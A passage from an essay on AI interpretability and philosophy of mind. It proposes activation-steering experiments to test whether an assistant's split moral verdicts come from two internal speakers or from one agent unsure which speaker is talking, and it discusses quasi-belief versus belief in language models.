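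Steering can also have unintended effects. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a model towards sadness also changed how strongly it represented anger. A direction meant for A might also make the model's tone warmer or make it more inclined to say "permissible". The experimenter should compare that direction with random directions of the same size and include plenty of dilemmas on which A is stricter. No one appears to have published this experiment. Moskvoretskii and colleagues come closest, but none of their four traits is a moral outlook.

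Success would show that the network can produce A's verdicts, but not that A produced any of the original 59%. Weakening A would be more informative. If the split came from A and B, steering away from A should leave only B's verdicts on every dilemma, and "permissible" should fall to about 5% on the promise dilemma. If the base model behaved this way and the post-trained version didn't, the assistant's split would need another explanation.

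### One agent unsure who is speaking

Even if every prediction comes true, a defender of the single-agent view could say that the network is one agent that is 60% confident that A is speaking. Some researchers already write this way. Marks and colleagues refer to the model's "credence" about what the Assistant is like, and Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change in what the model believes.

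But being unsure who is speaking is different from being unsure what is right. A historian might be 60% sure that A wrote an unsigned letter without any doubt about whether promises must be kept. To treat odds on who is speaking as moral doubt, we would have to assume that the agent identifies with whoever is speaking, or treats A and B as rival hypotheses about morality. On the second assumption, a good argument should change the odds because it is good, whereas for the historian it matters only as a clue to who wrote the letter.

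We would also need to decide whose beliefs count. A belief state, as Shai and colleagues use the term, is the set of probabilities an ideal observer would have, and a network can encode those without being an agent. Marks and colleagues speak of credence, but they prefer, like Andreas, to attribute beliefs to characters. For them, 60–40 odds inside the network would be moral doubt only if the Assistant itself was unsure. Chalmers ties quasi-beliefs to a conversation, so they could be uncertain at the start of each conversation and become confident once it contains a verdict.

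*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that philosophers must eventually determine whether a model has a quasi-belief or an actual belief. Friedman and Duede would look to behaviour for the answer, as would an interpretationist. But in this experiment, the descriptions "two speakers with weights of 0.6 and 0.4" and "one agent 60% sure that A is speaking" predict the same verdicts at every strength of steering, so neither explains the behaviour better.
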